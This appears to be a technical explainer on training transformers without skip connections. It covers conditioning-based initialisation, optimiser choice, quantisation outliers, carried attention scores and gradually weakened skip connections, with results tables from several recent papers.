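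On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, an unmodified 36-block transformer without skip connections stalled at a training loss of about 7.5. With modified activation functions and no normalisation, the exponential pattern reached 2.79, the uniform pattern 2.99 and the identity method 3.26. The exponential pattern therefore did better than the identity method, which preserves rank perfectly, even though for 512 tokens its stable rank is about 2 and its largest singular value is about 320 times its smallest. Its advantage probably comes from building information about word order into the tokens.

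An ordinary transformer still learned faster. On C4, a larger set of web text, a 32-block network with the exponential pattern needed about five times as many training steps to match it. Extra depth helped only in long runs. After 100,000 steps on WikiText-103, the 36-block network did better than those with 72 or 108 blocks, but after a million steps the 72-block network had the lowest loss, at 2.11 compared with 2.20 for the 36-block network.

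### The Jacobian of a block without a skip connection

Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) argued in *Always Skip Attention* that self-attention depends on skip connections in a way that other components do not. Later that year, Ji, Martens and colleagues showed in *Cutting the Skip* that a different initialisation can do much of what skip connections do for self-attention, without any change to the architecture.

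The analysis uses the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. A high value means some directions of the error signal almost vanish. If K is the Jacobian of an attention branch, the block's Jacobian is K + I with a skip connection and K without one. As in feedforward blocks, adding the identity evens out the singular values. For a diagonal K with entries 1 and 0.001, this lowers the condition number from 1,000 to about 2.

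Without the skip connection, K itself has to be well conditioned. Ji and colleagues write it as

K = (W_V W_O)ᵀ ⊗ A + E

where A is the attention matrix, W_V and W_O are the value and output weights, and E describes how the attention weights change when the tokens change. The singular values of the Kronecker product are the products of the singular values of its two factors. Its condition number is therefore the condition number of the weights times that of A.

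At ordinary initialisation, the attention matrix A is the main cause of poor conditioning. Attention is almost uniform, so A has one singular value near one and the rest near zero. In a simulation with ten tokens, Ji and colleagues found that A had a condition number of about 730, which fell to 1.1 when they added 5 to each token's attention score for itself.

The second number is easy to check. If each token's score for itself is b and all other scores are zero, the eigenvalues of A are 1 and, for every difference between tokens,

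(eᵇ − 1)/(eᵇ + n − 1)

For b = 5 and n = 10 tokens, this is 0.94. For 200 tokens it falls to 0.42, and b has to rise to about 8 to bring it back to 0.94. Small differences matter because condition numbers can multiply across layers. Over 12 layers, a condition number of 1.1 per layer can grow to at most 3.1, and one of 730 to about 10³⁴.

### The initialisation

Ji and colleagues bring the singular values of both factors closer together. They choose W_V and W_O so that their product is an orthogonal matrix times a constant, which makes all its singular values equal. For the query and key weights, they set

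W_Q W_Kᵀ = αZ + βI

where Z is a random matrix whose entries have variance 1/d. The identity term raises each token's score for itself, so A starts closer to the identity. The feedforward weights also start out orthogonal up to a scaling factor.

Their proof that K is then well conditioned requires E to be small. But when E is small, the attention weights hardly depend on the tokens, which is the saturation that led He and colleagues to reject identity attention. With the published settings for width 768 (α = 2 and β = 0.6), a random token's score for itself is about eight standard deviations above its scores for unrelated tokens. (The formulas in the appendix would give 27, because one variance is missing a factor of d.) Patches of a real image resemble each other, which narrows this gap and may explain why attention could still learn in practice.

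The argument also assumes that the worst-conditioned block limits the conditioning of the whole network. Ji and colleagues say that this assumption does not always hold and that they did not verify the condition it requires, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

### Results on images

ViT-Base, a 12-layer image transformer of width 768, was trained on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data, with either AdamW or SOAP as the optimiser. AdamW is a variant of Adam. SOAP also takes account of how the weights in a matrix interact, which makes its updates more even across directions.

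| ViT-Base | Accuracy with AdamW | Accuracy with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connections | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| No skip connections, standard initialisation | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| No skip connections, new initialisation | 78.1% | 80.8% |

The initialisation and the optimiser each recover most of the lost accuracy, and together they recover all of it. The lead over the best ordinary model is small, at 0.5 points, and Ji and colleagues turned off drop path for all models. Drop path, which randomly skips branches during training to reduce overfitting, does not work without skip connections, but ordinary models might have scored higher with it.

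The differences were larger in self-supervised training. Ji and colleagues trained ViT-Small, with 12 layers and a width of 384, using DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images, and then used the features to find the main object in each picture. On the VOC2012 image set, removing the skip connections raised the score from 32.3 to 53.5 under AdamW and from 49.4 to 63.2 under SOAP. Switching from AdamW to SOAP while keeping the skip connections helped almost as much as removing them under AdamW. Even a 9-layer model without skip connections scored 34.8 under AdamW, higher than the 12-layer model with them.

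The model without skip connections had mixed results at labelling every pixel in an image. Trained with AdamW, it did better than the model with skip connections on two of three datasets when the classifier used features from one layer, and on all three when it used features from several. Trained with SOAP and using features from several layers, it did worse on all three after 300 epochs, although its checkpoint from epoch 200 had been ahead.

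### Language models that are easier to compress

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) report in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* that the earlier method struggles beyond 12 layers. They trained a 24-layer language model with 194 million parameters on 13.1 billion tokens, using normalisation but no skip connections. They kept the orthogonal initialisation and used KL Shampoo, another optimiser that accounts for interactions between weights.

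The choice of optimiser matters because training can undo the orthogonal initialisation. The paper's theory compares two simplified updates. The first changes a weight matrix by the same amount in every direction, so an orthogonal matrix stays nearly orthogonal after a small step. The second changes every entry by the same amount, up or down, as AdamW roughly does. For a matrix of width d, the largest singular value of this second change is at least √d times the step size, so some directions change much more than others. These bounds apply to a single step and are not guaranteed to hold over the 50,000 steps of the actual training.

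They also multiplied the attention scores in layer ℓ by 1.1^(−ℓ), which lowered the training loss. By layer 24, this reduces the scores to about a tenth of their original size, which by itself makes attention more uniform. Keeping each attention matrix close to the identity is therefore not the only thing that matters in a deep network.

The study was motivated by quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The simplest form spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest numbers, so outliers make it inaccurate. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one is 1,000, the 256 values available with 8 bits are about 4 apart, and nearly all the activations round to the same value.

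Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues measured outliers by excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised activations minus three. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution and large when a few values are extreme. A dense orthogonal matrix makes each output a sum of many inputs, which divides the excess kurtosis by roughly the width if the inputs are independent. A skip connection carries each input forward unmixed. Adding a Gaussian branch of equal variance reduces the excess kurtosis only to a quarter of its original value, and a weaker branch reduces it less. This explains why skip connections preserve outliers, but not how the outliers arise.

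After training, the excess kurtosis in layer 16 was 0.26 in the model without skip connections and about 40,500 in an ordinary model trained with AdamW. This difference is weak evidence about rank, because identical tokens can also have Gaussian entries. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of common sense. Models in the first row stored weights and activations in 16 bits, and those in the other rows stored weights in 8 bits.

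| Bits per activation | Skip connections, AdamW | Skip connections, KL Shampoo | No skip connections, KL Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, no quantisation | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.435 |
| 12 | 0.378 | 0.453 | 0.433 |
| 8 | 0.369 | 0.402 | 0.429 |
| 6 | 0.380 | 0.348 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 0.340 | 0.345 | 0.346 |

Removing the skip connections lowers the score by 0.017 at full precision and helps only at 8 and 6 bits. Guessing would score about 0.35 on these tests, so the model without skip connections loses about a sixth of the best ordinary model's margin over guessing. It also trained at 1.70 steps per second, compared with 4.77 for the ordinary model with AdamW, mainly because KL Shampoo is slow.

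### Carrying attention scores from layer to layer

Another way to slow collapse is to stop attention from becoming uniform as soon as the tokens become similar. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* does this by giving each layer a running average of the attention scores:

Hₗ = α′Hₗ₋₁ + (1 − α′) × (scores of layer ℓ)

Softmax is then applied to H. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, models of memory in which a hidden state changes over time. Standard attention corresponds to a hidden state that adjusts instantly.

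For attention without skip connections, the paper replaces the cubic bound of Dong and colleagues with the larger of a cubic and a linear term. The new bound allows the token spread to shrink by a constant factor per layer instead of being cubed. Because it is only an upper bound, it does not prove that collapse is slower.

In the two-token example, suppose the gap between the tokens starts at 1, the first layer uses its own scores, and α′ is 0.5 after that. After four layers the gap is 7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5 × 10⁻²⁵ for ordinary attention and 0.004 if the attention matrix never changes. Once the tokens are similar, the new scores hardly distinguish them and the old differences in H halve at every layer, so attention still becomes uniform, but later than in ordinary attention.

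The experiments without skip connections used ViT-Tiny, whose full version has 5.5 million parameters. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Layers | Ordinary attention | Attention with carried scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 85.7% |
| 8 | 48.6% | 80.3% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Carrying scores forward from earlier layers made four layers useful instead of two, but at 12 layers both versions performed no better than chance. Part of the gain must have another cause, because the modified network was already ten points better with a single layer, where there are no earlier scores to carry.

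The method also helped in models that kept their skip connections, lowering the perplexity of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on WikiText-103 from 22.87 to 20.70. These models also changed the relative weights of the skip connection and the attention branch, so the improvement does not come from the carried scores alone.

### When lower rank helps

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, weaken the skip connections gradually instead of removing them. Layer l of L multiplies its skip path by

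αₗ = 1 − (1 − α_min) l/L

so that early layers are close to ordinary ones and the last layer has strength α_min. They argue that full-strength skip connections keep feeding fine detail from the input into layers that should represent what a picture shows.

This was tested in masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images. In a 12-layer encoder with α_min = 0.6, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the features of ImageNet pictures rose from 67.8% to 72.7%. The accuracy of classifying each picture by its nearest neighbours rose from 27.4% to 63.9%. However, when the whole network was trained further on the labels, accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 83.6% without the change.

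Unlike the original autoencoder, the new model also had connections from the encoder to the decoder, the part that reconstructs the picture. In a smaller test on 100 ImageNet classes, removing these connections lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 61.5%. The decoder needs fine detail, and the encoder can discard that detail only if it reaches the decoder another way.

An experiment with SiT-XL/2, an image generator, separates the effects of the two changes. After 400,000 training steps without either change, the model's FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 17.2. Adding the long connections lowered it to 16.5, and weakening the skip connections as well lowered it to 11.8.

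Zhang and colleagues found that weaker skip connections tended to produce features with a lower effective rank and higher classification accuracy. The link was clearest early in training. They report effective rank as an entropy rather than its exponential, and their values for two sizes of autoencoder lie between 3.78 and 4.66, which correspond to effective ranks of about 44 to 106. Even the lowest is far from rank one. They calculated these values from a covariance matrix, which squares the singular values, so the effective rank of the activations would be higher.

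A network can benefit from losing directions that its task does not need, such as those that encode the exact texture of a background. But a full collapse leaves only one direction, which cannot represent many different objects and is unrelated to the task before training. If the tokens become identical, attention also loses the gradients it would need to recover.

The skip connections in these experiments were also much stronger than the 0.02 at which Hofmann and Mäder's language models collapsed. The best results came from models with a skip strength of 0.6 or 0.7 in the last layer and higher strengths in the earlier ones. Training became unstable at strengths of 0.4 and below.

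Whether lower rank helps also depends on the training objective. Zhang and colleagues note that their method does not extend easily to contrastive learning, which trains a network to push the representations of different images apart and so favours a higher rank. The evidence that low rank itself improves features is only correlational, because weakening the skip connections also changes other properties of the network.

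### Use in large models

No large deployed model is known to work without skip connections. Zhang and colleagues observe that nearly all modern large models use standard skip connections. The main alternatives in recent language models, such as the hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V4, add skip paths instead of removing them. The 194-million-parameter language model is much smaller than these models. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues list greater depth, larger models and the loss of accuracy at full precision as open problems.
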